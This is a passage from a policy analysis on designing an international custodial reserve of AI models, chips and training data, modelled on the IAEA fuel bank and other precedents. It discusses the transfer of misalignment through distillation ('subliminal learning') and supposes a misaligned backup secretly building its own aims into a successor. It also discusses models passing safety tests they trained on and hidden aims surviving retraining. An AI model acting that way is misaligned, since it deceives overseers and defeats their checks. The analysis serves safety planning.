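Fixing the criteria in advance still makes sense, and is arguably more important for AI. Once the successor has failed, each rival will have some idea whether it gains or loses from opening the reserve, and will argue accordingly. Before then, neither can be sure. The criteria would have to be new, because the IAEA's criteria concern an individual applicant's supply and record.

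A neutral owner is also worth keeping, although ownership protects a reserve of AI less than one of uranium. Owning its uranium helped the IAEA resist a supplier veto, but a custodian could legally own a set of model weights while the depositor kept using a secret copy. A custodian can mainly offer a decision by someone outside the dispute, backed by physical control of the stored copy.

The rule that the reserve is used only as a last resort also carries over to AI, but for a different reason. The rule stops the fuel bank from undercutting commercial sellers. For AI, it would stop the rivals from treating the reserve as spare capacity and would minimize how often anyone runs the models.

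The fuel bank's original bargain was to assure countries a supply of fuel if they refrained from enriching uranium themselves. Ho and colleagues would offer a similar bargain for AI, giving countries access to the Collaborative's technology if they accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Two rivals would need a similar exchange, in which each gave up its private backups in return for a share in a common one. The fuel bank could let its customers keep the right to enrich, but an AI reserve would add very little if both rivals openly kept their own backups.

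Such an exchange has to look fair to the weaker side. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A reserve stocked only with American models would invite the same reaction from Beijing. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, a reserve is unlikely until Washington and Beijing both seriously fear a failed successor.

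### Smallpox virus in two laboratories

Governments have agreed to keep the smallpox virus, like uranium, under international rules. After vaccination wiped out the disease, the World Health Organization (WHO) asked countries to destroy their samples or send them to an approved laboratory. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the issue, 65 laboratories had done so by November 1978, and ten still had samples at the end of that month. By 1983 the only declared stocks were in the United States and the Soviet Union. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a research centre near Novosibirsk.

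The stored virus resembles a set of model weights much more closely than stored uranium does. It multiplies, so a thief needs only a trace, and the laboratory might not notice the loss. It is also dangerous as stored, whereas the uranium in a fuel bank would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

Nobody can prove that the two declared smallpox stocks are the only ones. Deccan Herald's *Why we still need smallpox* notes that the public health community assumes other countries acted in good faith. That assumption has already failed, though harmlessly, when six forgotten samples turned up in an American laboratory (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). If a laboratory can lose track of smallpox, a government could surely hide a computer file deliberately.

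Destroying every smallpox sample would not permanently prevent people from obtaining the virus. Researchers have read smallpox DNA from the remains of two people buried in Chile, although Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) explains that recreating the virus would take deliberate laboratory work. Similarly, a country that honestly deletes its AI model weights still has people who know how to train another model.

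Inspection is the encouraging part of this precedent. A 2007 resolution requires WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years, according to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. Its teams visited Vector in November 2025 and Atlanta in April and May 2026, according to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*. Two hostile powers have therefore kept admitting an international body to some of their most sensitive laboratories. But the inspectors check safety and security at the declared sites. They do not control access to the virus or search for hidden stocks.

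The arrangement has also lasted far longer than many governments wanted. Lev Sandakhchiev, who ran Vector, recalled in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that there was great pressure to agree to destroy the stocks as a way to build confidence between the superpowers. In 2005, WHO's member states decided not to destroy the two stocks yet (Tanne, 2005, *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*).

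Countries argued again in 2011 over whether to destroy the smallpox stocks. Iran led those that wanted immediate destruction, arguing that the stocks might fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could now develop vaccines without the live virus. The United States said it needed more research. It and Russia asked for five more years and got three, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* (2011). Both countries still had their stocks in August 2026.

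There may be good scientific reasons for the delay, but the two countries that benefit from keeping the virus are also the ones that would have to destroy it. Closing an AI reserve could be delayed in the same way if its founders left the end date for later. They could instead agree at the start that the custodian will delete the models on a set date unless both rivals vote to renew the reserve.

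### The seed vault in Svalbard

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside an Arctic mountain, holds duplicates of seeds from gene banks around the world. The gene banks keep ownership of what they send. Norway stores the sealed boxes but has no right to open them or give the seeds to anyone else.

One depositor, the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), has needed its seeds back. It lost normal access to its main collection, near Aleppo, during the Syrian civil war. In 2015 it began withdrawing its duplicates from Svalbard. It grew new plants from them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back. The fuel bank has had no comparable success. However, ICARDA's withdrawal was easy because the seeds were harmless and already belonged to it.

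Letting depositors keep ownership would probably make it easier to persuade governments and companies to contribute models. The sealed boxes would also appeal to them, since a leading developer would not want a custodian studying its work. But the vault's rule that depositors can take back their property at any time would defeat the purpose of an AI reserve, because either rival could withdraw its old model whenever it wanted to defect. A depositor could keep legal title but would have to give up the right to withdraw. The custodian would also need some way to test what was in the box, because a rival might deposit a model that did not work.

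The fuel bank is the closest precedent overall, because it is the only one of the three where an outside body decides whether to release the contents. The smallpox stocks are a much better guide to security. They show that rivals will accept regular inspection of something dangerous and easy to copy, but also that inspection does not settle whether secret copies exist. The seed vault is most useful as a model for attracting deposits. It is also the only one that has returned anything to a user in an emergency, and no hostile power objected when it did.

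## What to put in the reserve and how much

The fuel bank stores one substance for one purpose, but an AI reserve would have to meet several needs if a shared successor failed. Investigators would have to find out what was wrong with the successor. Hospitals, power grids and other essential services would need another AI, as would the people defending computer networks, possibly against the successor itself. Later, the rivals would have to train a replacement. No single item could do all of this, and the most useful items are also the most dangerous to keep.

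### Five candidates

Nobody has tested a reserve of this kind, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Item | Use after a failure | Danger in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's last national model | All four jobs, given enough chips | Very high, because a government could run a stolen copy at once |
| A weaker model both sides have examined | Routine services and some of the investigation | Moderate |
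| Training data and recipe | Training a replacement, over months | Low for most thieves, high for a state with many chips |
| Idle chips | Running any stored model or training a new one | Nothing to copy, but worth seizing |
| Evaluation tools | Examining the successor and the backups | Low, unless the successor learns the tests |

The last national models are the strongest candidates for the reserve. Each government would have run its country's services on its own model until the handover, so its staff and software could return to it fairly easily. It is harder to decide who should receive the models. If the custodian returned each one to its depositor, the side with the better model would regain its lead. Giving both models to both sides would hand the leader's better model to its rival. The custodian could avoid this choice by running the models on its own chips, but only if the reserve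 had enough of them.

A weaker model that experts on both sides have examined would cause fewer disputes, because neither rival would learn much by stealing it and both would have some reason to trust it. It could probably schedule hospital staff or help balance a power grid, but it would be little use for defending a network against a much stronger system.

The recipe is the code, the settings and the order of the training stages. With the recipe, the data and enough chips, engineers could train a new model and try to correct the fault during training, whereas a finished backup keeps any faults it already has. The files are not large. A big model might train on fifty trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read), which would take up about 200 terabytes at four bytes each. The custodian should also keep the successor's own training data and copies of the successor saved at intervals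 during training, so that investigators could look for when the fault appeared.

Evaluation tools are tests of a model's behaviour and programs for studying its internal workings. They are cheap, and a thief could do little harm with them. But the successor must never see the tests, because a model that has trained on a test can pass it without having the quality it measures. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI research skill, keeps its eight tasks private for this reason. It also used another AI to check every run for cheating, and people confirmed each flagged case. A useful set of tools would therefore come with a model and some trained people.

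### Three levels of readiness

The custodian could keep files only, files with chips switched off beside them, or a system that is already running.

| Level | Cost | Time to start | Exposure to theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | Very low | Months, or longer if the successor runs on most of the world's chips | Lowest, because few people need access |
| Files with chips switched off | High, mostly for buying chips and keeping a power connection | Hours to days, if staff practise | Low for the files, but whoever takes the site gets a working system |
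| Running system | Highest, with electricity and operators as well | Minutes | Highest, because the weights are in use and outsiders receive answers |

These times are estimates. Loading the model would be quick, since a 10-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabytes a second. If the reserve held only model files, the delay would come from finding chips to run them on, much as a fuel bank's customers couldn't use uranium without a reactor.

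Switched-off chips solve that problem but may not start when someone needs them. Regular drills with a small, harmless model would test the power, cooling, networks and staff without anyone opening the sealed weights.

A running system is much easier to steal from. According to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a company may be unable to protect its model weights from a determined state without a government's help. A developer can also copy a running model's abilities without taking its weights, by training a weaker model on its outputs, which is called *distillation*. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A reserve that answered governments' questions every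 day could have its abilities copied in the same way.

The contents can be kept at different levels of readiness. The custodian could run the weaker model all the time on a few chips to watch the successor, keep a larger set of chips switched off, and store the national models as sealed files. The models most worth stealing would then spend the least time in use, but nobody would have practised with them before the emergency.

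### What the chips would cost

Weights cost almost nothing to keep. Take a model with 5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in 2 bytes:

5 × 10¹² × 2 bytes = 10¹³ bytes = 10 terabytes

One large hard drive can hold that, though the custodian would want several copies in different places.

Running the model is another matter. To answer at a useful speed, the chips must hold all the weights in their own fast memory. Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a standard unit, has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 125 of them:

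10,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 125

Jaffe and Sherburn price an hour on an H100 at $2.50, so renting 125 chips would cost about $2.7 million a year. One copy of a model can serve many users at once, but a country would need many copies.

A custodian would probably prefer to buy chips, because rented ones are in someone else's building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that leading AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips and hardware worth billions of dollars, which implies a price in the tens of thousands of dollars per chip. Suppose, for illustration, that a modern chip costs $50,000 installed and does the work of 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's B200 and B300 do. Each H100-equivalent then costs $20,000. The $150 million that donors pledged to the fuel bank would buy 7,500 H100-equivalents, enough for about 60 copies of the model.

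Two existing sites give a sense of scale. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite pictures of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power supply from the visible cooling equipment and its chips from Huawei's sales. They put its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

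| Purpose | H100-equivalents | Comparable site | Illustrative purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the successor, with 10 copies of the model | 1,250 | None | $25 million |
| Run essential services | 85,000 | Horinger | $1.7 billion |
| Train a leading model quickly | 1.13 million | Colossus 2 | $23 billion |

The figure for essential services, 5 per cent of OpenAI's chips, is a guess. The research group Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A designer would need to list the services that must not stop and measure how much AI each one uses. The reserve has to be large enough to run all of them at once.

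The middle reserve could also train a replacement, but slowly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the most expensive training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. If all of that money went on H100 chips at $2.50 an hour each, the 2026 run would use 440 million chip-hours. A reserve of 85,000 H100s would take about seven months to finish the 2026 run and three and a half years to finish the 2028 run. The chips could not serve hospitals in the meantime. A reserve as big as Colossus 2 could finish the 2026 run in 16 days, but it would also be one of the most powerful AI sites in the world.

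The middle reserve would cost $1.7 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of AI companies' annual capital spending, which Epoch AI says is approaching $1 trillion. Money is therefore not the main obstacle. A cheaper version would own no chips. Data-centre owners would sign contracts to hand over a share of their machines in an emergency, much as the British fuel scheme relies on export licences instead of a stock. It would share that scheme's weakness, since the owners might refuse. They might also be unable to comply if the successor was running on those machines.

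### How fast the reserve would age

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A reserve that began with 1 per cent of the total and bought no more chips would have 0.3 per cent after one year and 0.09 per cent after two. A hospital's needs grow more slowly, although it will probably hand more of its work to AI each year.

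Chips also wear out and lose their manufacturer's support. Replacing a quarter of the middle reserve every year would cost the custodian about $425 million a year, less whatever the old chips sold for. Staff would have to check that every stored model still ran on the new chips. Keeping a few old chips with their original software would be a sensible precaution.

How fast the models become outdated is harder to estimate. Jaffe and Sherburn measured one skill, choosing good experiments in AI research. A model proposed experiments, a second AI wrote the code and ran them on a single H100, and the first model used the results to decide what to try next, for up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts did each task under the same conditions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert to make the same progress.

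By this measure the leading models have doubled in efficiency about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a year-old model is one-sixteenth as efficient as the leading ones. But any doubling time from 1.7 to 5 months fits the data, so the gap could be anywhere from about 5-fold to 130-fold. The fast trend is also less than a year old, and before it began, doubling took 14 months.

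The factor of sixteen also overstates how much worse the old model's work would be. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final results after the full 40 hours, the leading models' scores doubled every 14.6 months, so a year-old model is behind by a factor of about 1.8. An old backup can do respectable research, but it needs much more chip time, which would be scarce in an emergency. Letting a model think for longer between experiments helped only a little. It made Claude Opus 5.0 an estimated 1.38 times as efficient for 53 per cent more money. That is worth about six weeks of progress, and the true gain may have been zero.

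Investigating a failed successor would be harder than these tasks, which come with a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of both models they tried fell by roughly half. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a backup would help less in finding a hidden fault than its test results imply.

The custodian could replace models on different schedules for different jobs. It might use the same examined model for essential services for years, but request a new research model every three months so that the newest was never more than about one doubling behind. It would have no reason to discard the old models, because ten years of quarterly deposits at 10 terabytes each would total only 400 terabytes.

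This schedule works only while somebody is still training models without the shared successor's help.

### Backups with the same flaw

A backup is useful only if it is sound when the successor is not. If q is the chance that the backup is flawed given that the successor is flawed, the reserve works in a fraction 1 − q of the successor's failures. To illustrate, if two unrelated systems each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw, q is 10 per cent and the reserve works nine times in ten. If a common cause raises q to 60 per cent, it works four times in ten. Testing the backup on its own might not show which case applies.

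Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs were different. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. It suggests overlapping training data and similar tuning and designs as causes. These are ordinary mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about misaligned aims, but ordinary mistakes can also do serious harm in a system that runs a power grid.

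The American and Chinese models may also be related. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that distilling American models is the core of Chinese companies' strategy. They say, for example, that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with the companies it accuses, is neutral. But if they are right, a reserve with one model from each country has less variety than it seems to, because a fault in the American model could have passed into the Chinese one, and from both into a successor that learned from them.

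Experiments since 2025 show that distillation can pass on preferences as well as skills. In the best-known one, Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, though nothing in them mentioned birds. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through training data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on bad advice in a narrow field until they misbehaved more widely, then used them to teach clean copies of the same models on harmless prompts. The copies became misaligned, even when they wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only supplied the likelihood of each word. Inspectors who searched this data for harmful content would have found very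 little. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) likewise reports that a model's traits are affected by which model generated its training data.

For a reserve, the important dispute is whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student models to be related. Every network begins training from random numbers, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must start from the same ones. If so, a custodian could avoid the problem by accepting only models that started from different random numbers.

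Later experiments weaken that assurance. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small "teacher" models a favourite animal, had them write numbers, and trained "student" models on those numbers. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the animal more than any of the comparison students, whose teachers had no favourite. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students were affected, and their chance of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 per cent were affected, typically by less than one point. Some transfer occurred even between models of different designs.

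So unrelated models are much safer than related ones, but still carry some risk. The evidence also comes from conditions very different from those of a real reserve. Most of these models had 160 million parameters, about a thirty-thousandth of the 5 trillion in the example above, and the trait tested was a preference for particular animals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about the whole effect in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a retraining method that uses less computation because it adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals alone. The transfer vanished when they retrained the whole model, and it often vanished when they changed the model's standing instructions. This casts some doubt on the misalignment result, since Askin and colleagues used LoRA too. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they retrained a whole model, so the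 effect cannot be only a by-product of LoRA. A designer should treat inherited flaws as a real possibility, though nobody yet knows how large the risk is.

No experiment has tested a backup that helped to design the successor. If the backup was misaligned, it could have deliberately built its own aims into the new system, and q would then be close to 100 per cent. The last national models are the most likely designers, because each side would want its best AI to work on the project. Sealing a copy before the design work began would not help, since the copy would have the same weights and presumably the same aims.

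### What an independent backup would take

An independent backup would need its own random starting weights and preferably a different design. Its training data could not include anything written by the successor or by the models the successor learned from. That is a severe restriction, because the internet is now full of AI-generated text. The builders might have to rely on writing from before about 2022, plus later material they could confirm was written by humans. A separate team would tune the backup, which could take no part in designing or approving the successor.

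The custodian could then check whether the model really behaved differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to the same open-ended questions. They measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than apart, since answers with a lot of common structure compress well together. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, although the link was modest. When answering by majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their differences made about a tenth fewer errors than equally capable groups. The method needs only the models' answers, so depositors would not have to reveal their weights. However, it measures shared mistakes and does not directly test for shared aims.

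An independent model would be considerably less capable. Its builders would have to do without distillation, which Anthropic says lets a developer acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them separately. The model would also lack recent knowledge, and the builders would have to pay for a whole training run, which for a leading model could cost nearly as much as the middle chip reserve. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized powers to pool their chips and researchers to build their own advanced AI. Such a project could supply a model from outside both national families, though it would probably trail the leaders. Openly released models, a rough guide to what followers can manage, were already more than six months behind in late 2025.

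Repairing a flawed backup might be cheaper than building an independent one. Askin and colleagues found that retraining their misaligned models on good examples from almost any field nearly eliminated the misbehaviour. But they had caused the misbehaviour themselves and had a test that detected it. A backup with hidden aims could pass the same test before and after retraining, so the test would not show whether the repair had worked.

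Storing both kinds would therefore make sense. The custodian would keep the last national models for their strength, and at least one weaker, independent model in case the national models had the successor's flaw. In an emergency, staff would use the independent model and the evaluation tools to examine the national models before letting them run anything. If both national models failed, staff would have to rely on the independent one. It might be enough to keep the hospitals open, but even with its help the rivals would need a long time to train anything better.

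## Choosing who holds it and where

A custodian would have to keep these models and chips in some country, under that country's laws. The United States and China must both accept the custodian, because a country that distrusts it will keep a private backup instead of relying on the reserve. The custodian should gain nothing by opening the reserve early or keeping it shut. Its staff must be able to guard some of the most valuable files in the world and run tens of thousands of chips. It must also be able to refuse either government when it demands something the rules forbid.

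Few potential custodians are both disinterested and strong. A country that could defy both rivals almost certainly has its own AI ambitions and is probably allied with one of them, while a country with no stake in the contest is usually too weak to defy anyone. The IAEA is also weak, because it has no soldiers and does not own the warehouse that holds its uranium, so it relies on a treaty with Kazakhstan. An AI custodian would need a similar treaty with its host country.

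### The host agreement with Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan offered to host the fuel bank in July 2011, after the IAEA asked for volunteers. The host had to be a country without nuclear weapons and fully open to inspectors, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*. Kazakhstan had given up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and its Ulba plant had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*. An AI rule similar to the ban on nuclear-armed hosts would exclude any country with its own leading AI company.

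Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the agreement in Astana on 27 August 2015. Interfax's *Kazakhstan and IAEA sign accord to create intl LEU bank* (2015) reports that representatives of all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, attended the ceremony. NTI's *Sam Nunn Lauds Kazakhstan’s Commitment to Nonproliferation at LEU Bank Signing Ceremony* called it the first international fuel bank that no single country controls.

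The IAEA's *Acuerdo entre el Organismo Internacional de Energía Atómica y el Gobierno* (2017) gives the agency legal possession and control of the uranium. Kazakh law applies in the store except where the agreement provides otherwise, but nobody can take the IAEA to court over its property unless it waives its immunity. Even then, no court can enforce a judgment by taking the uranium. The agreement also bars Kazakhstan from searching, requisitioning, confiscating, expropriating or otherwise interfering with the agency's property, whether by government order, court ruling or new legislation.

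The Ulba plant owns and manages the store, an 880-square-metre warehouse, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage. Kazakhstan covers the electricity, heating and local staff, while the agency pays for the uranium, its own monitoring equipment and the shipping. Kazakh authorities guard the site and are responsible for its security. The IAEA may add locks, seals and instruments to check that nobody is removing or sabotaging the uranium, but this does not make it responsible for security.

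**Who may enter.** Normally nobody may go near the uranium without the consent of the IAEA's Director General. Kazakhstan's regulators may enter without it to carry out legally required inspections, as may the plant's staff to do work contracted by the IAEA. The authorities may also do so in an emergency, or when the threat of one requires urgent action. The plant must record every such visit and report it to the IAEA as soon as possible.

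These exceptions carry little risk for uranium. Each cylinder holds about a tonne and a half, so an official who came in on a pretext could not leave with one unnoticed. The same exceptions would be dangerous for AI weights, which a visitor with the right access could quickly copy. A host will always want its firefighters to be able to enter a burning building, and an AI agreement could allow that while still forbidding anyone to be alone with a readable copy of a model.

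Local employees are another weak point. Under the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), the authorities generally may not arrest IAEA officials. Officials who are Kazakh citizens lack that protection, though the authorities cannot prosecute them for what they say or do in their official role. The plant's workers are not on the list of protected people. A host government that wanted a copy of the weights could therefore pressure engineers who live and have families in the country. An AI custodian could reduce this risk by giving the most sensitive jobs to people from other countries and excluding citizens of either rival.

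**Electricity.** Unlike stored uranium, chips need electricity to be useful. A reserve of 85,000 H100-equivalents, the size suggested earlier for essential services, might draw about 100 megawatts. A host could disable it by cutting the supply, without touching the custodian's property. Kazakhstan has promised that if a utility service to the fuel bank fails, or seems about to, it will give the IAEA's needs the same importance as those of its most important government institutions. The custodian of an AI reserve would want that promise and its own generators.

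Kazakhstan has also promised not to obstruct shipments, but the IAEA must send it a list of goods at least 90 days before any import or export. Power companies can usually wait that long because they order fuel well in advance, but 90 days would be far too long for hospitals that had just lost their AI. An AI agreement would therefore need to let the custodian send weights or answer users' requests without asking the host country first.

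Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the fuel bank needed a transit agreement as well as a willing host. The IAEA announced that its Board of Governors had approved an agreement with Russia for transit to and from the bank at the same time as the host agreement. In September 2018, Tenex, a Russian state company, was contracted to handle the transport across Russia. An AI reserve with distant users would similarly depend on network cables that cross other countries. Fewer neighbours could cut off a reserve on a coast with cables running in several directions.

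If Kazakhstan and the IAEA cannot settle a dispute over the fuel bank, it goes to three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and those two pick the chair. If one side fails to choose within six months of the other's choice, or the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chair within another six, the President of the International Court of Justice can make the appointment. An unwilling host could therefore delay the hearing by a year. That might be tolerable in a dispute over storage costs, but an emergency that required the AI reserve could be over by then.

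The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 and lasts ten years. It renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives written notice at least a year before the end, so the deadline for stopping the first renewal passed in January 2026. Neither side appears to have given notice, and later events indirectly support this. Kazakhstan and the IAEA have agreed on a roadmap for nuclear cooperation up to 2036, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Kazakhstan strengthens ties with IAEA*. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and the IAEA Reaffirm Commitment to Further Strengthening Multifaceted Cooperation* reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, praised the bank's successful operation. The agreement should therefore renew on 31 January 2027 and run until 2037.

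Before then, the two sides can agree to end it. Either side can also end it alone, with a year's notice, if the other has committed a serious breach, and the arbitrators would settle any dispute about the breach. If a breach by Kazakhstan forces the bank to leave the country, Kazakhstan pays for the move. If the ten years run out, the IAEA pays. A Kazakh government that changed its mind in 2028 would have to wait nine years, persuade the IAEA to leave, or break the agreement.

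The custodian should choose a second site before it needs one. A year's notice would be ample time to move AI models, but it might not be enough to find another country with a suitable building and 100 megawatts of spare power.

A more drastic solution is to remove the host's authority altogether. Harvey describes a 2008 German proposal for an enrichment plant on international territory. A country would cede its sovereign and administrative rights over a piece of land to the IAEA, which would handle licensing, inspection, enforcement and customs control. Harvey thought this was a distant prospect because it would have been a large new job for the agency. For AI, this arrangement would remove the regulator's right to enter, which is the most awkward of the three exceptions. The site would still depend on the surrounding country for power, roads and probably protection.

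### Venezuela's gold and Russia's bonds

The agreement with Kazakhstan has worked, but nobody with real power has tried to break it. Other custodians have had to choose between a depositor and their own government.

Venezuela kept about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. In late 2018 Nicolás Maduro's government tried to withdraw it, and the Bank did not hand it over. A few months later Britain recognised the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as interim president. Maduro and Guaidó each appointed people to run Venezuela's central bank, and both groups claimed the gold. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that British judges must accept the British government's decision on who is a country's president. The High Court ruled against Maduro's side the next year. The gold was still in London when American forces seized Maduro in January 2026.

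The Bank of England kept Venezuela's gold safe, but Venezuela lost the use of it because the host country changed its view of who spoke for Venezuela. An AI custodian could face the same question after a coup or disputed election in one of the rival countries. The founding agreement should therefore settle who speaks for each depositor and how the custodian decides between competing claimants. Leaving this to the host's foreign ministry would let the host freeze the reserve without breaking its promises.

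Euroclear, a company in Brussels, looks after securities for banks and governments. It holds roughly €190 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, which the European Union froze after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the EU began taking most of Euroclear's profit on the frozen money to help Ukraine. In December 2025 EU governments made the freeze indefinite, so they no longer had to renew it unanimously every six months. They also discussed using the money itself to back a loan to Ukraine. Belgium objected, fearing that it might have to repay Russia if a court later ruled against the plan, and EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow the same month.

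Many people think the freeze was right, given the invasion, but the way it developed matters for the design of a reserve. The EU froze the assets, then took the income, then debated using the capital. A country hosting an AI reserve could move in similar steps, first suspending one rival's access, then borrowing some idle chips for its own emergency, and only later considering whether to use the models. Belgium's resistance is mildly reassuring, since it shows a host may protect a deposit when it fears for its own finances and reputation. But Beijing would still have good reason to be wary of a European host.

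Kazakhstan's promises to the IAEA would, on paper, prevent it from freezing the uranium in this way, since that would count as interference. But the agency's immunity covers its own property, and Venezuela and Russia still owned their deposits. This is an argument for transferring legal ownership of an AI reserve to the custodian, even if depositors dislike it. A host that wanted to punish a rival would then have to take property from an international body to which both it and the rival belonged.

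### Iran's enriched uranium

Before the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors have not been able to check how much survived or where it is. In May 2026 Kazakhstan offered to take the stockpile if Washington and Tehran reached an agreement, according to Al Arabiya's *Kazakhstan offers to take Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief says* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Will US take up Kazakhstan's offer to host Iran's uranium stockpile?* quotes the IAEA chief, Rafael Grossi, as saying "we have a place where this could be stored safely", because the IAEA already has its fuel bank there.

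The host agreement does not cover Iran's uranium. It limits the bank to 60 cylinders of uranium enriched to about 4.95 per cent and bars Kazakhstan and the IAEA from using the store for anything else. The Times of Central Asia therefore concluded that Iran's uranium would need new legal documents, financing and custody rules, and probably a separate building. An AI custodian would have the same problem if its founding agreement listed particular models, so the agreement would need a procedure for admitting new ones.

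New documents can be negotiated, but Rozanskij (2026), in *The Kazakh route for negotiations on Iranian uranium*, identifies trust as the larger obstacle. If the deal failed, Iran would want its uranium back, and only Russia and China could guarantee its return. Kazakhstan could store the uranium but could hardly return it against American wishes. In November 2026 the secretary of Iran's security council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran would "not remove a single atom" of its enriched uranium and had told Moscow so, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). The Kazakh offer has so far produced no results.

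Iran also has a quarrel with the IAEA itself. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack, and Iran suspended cooperation with it. Whether or not the accusation was fair, an organisation that judges a country's conduct will struggle to persuade it to hand over its most valuable material. An AI reserve should therefore have one body to hold the models and another to investigate whether anyone has cheated, so that a country angered by the investigators' findings has less reason to withdraw its models.

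Iran would be giving up its uranium under pressure from a much stronger enemy, and no great power has promised to defend the deposit. An AI reserve would be different because the United States and China would each have strong reasons to stop the other from bullying the custodian. Even a weak custodian could resist an improper demand from one by warning that the other would find out at once, and it could make sure of that by reporting every demand to both. This protection would fail if the two rivals made a joint demand, or if one of them had stopped caring how the other reacted.

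### The order to Anthropic

A leading AI company has skills that the other candidates lack, because it already guards valuable model weights and runs huge numbers of chips. The events of June 2026 are a good test of whether such a company could also be independent.

On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national", wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that the government cited national security and that the two sides disagreed about a possible security flaw in the model. Anthropic cut off all its customers, Americans included, because blocking only foreign nationals would have been difficult. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions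 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that the models came back on 1 July.

The government did not take the weights, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. The order also concerned a commercial product, whereas a custodian would have a treaty behind it. Even so, the episode is strong evidence against relying on a company alone, because one letter stopped access worldwide. If the kind of emergency the reserve is meant for had happened during the interruption, foreign governments would have had to ask Washington for help. A Chinese company would be at least as exposed to its own government.

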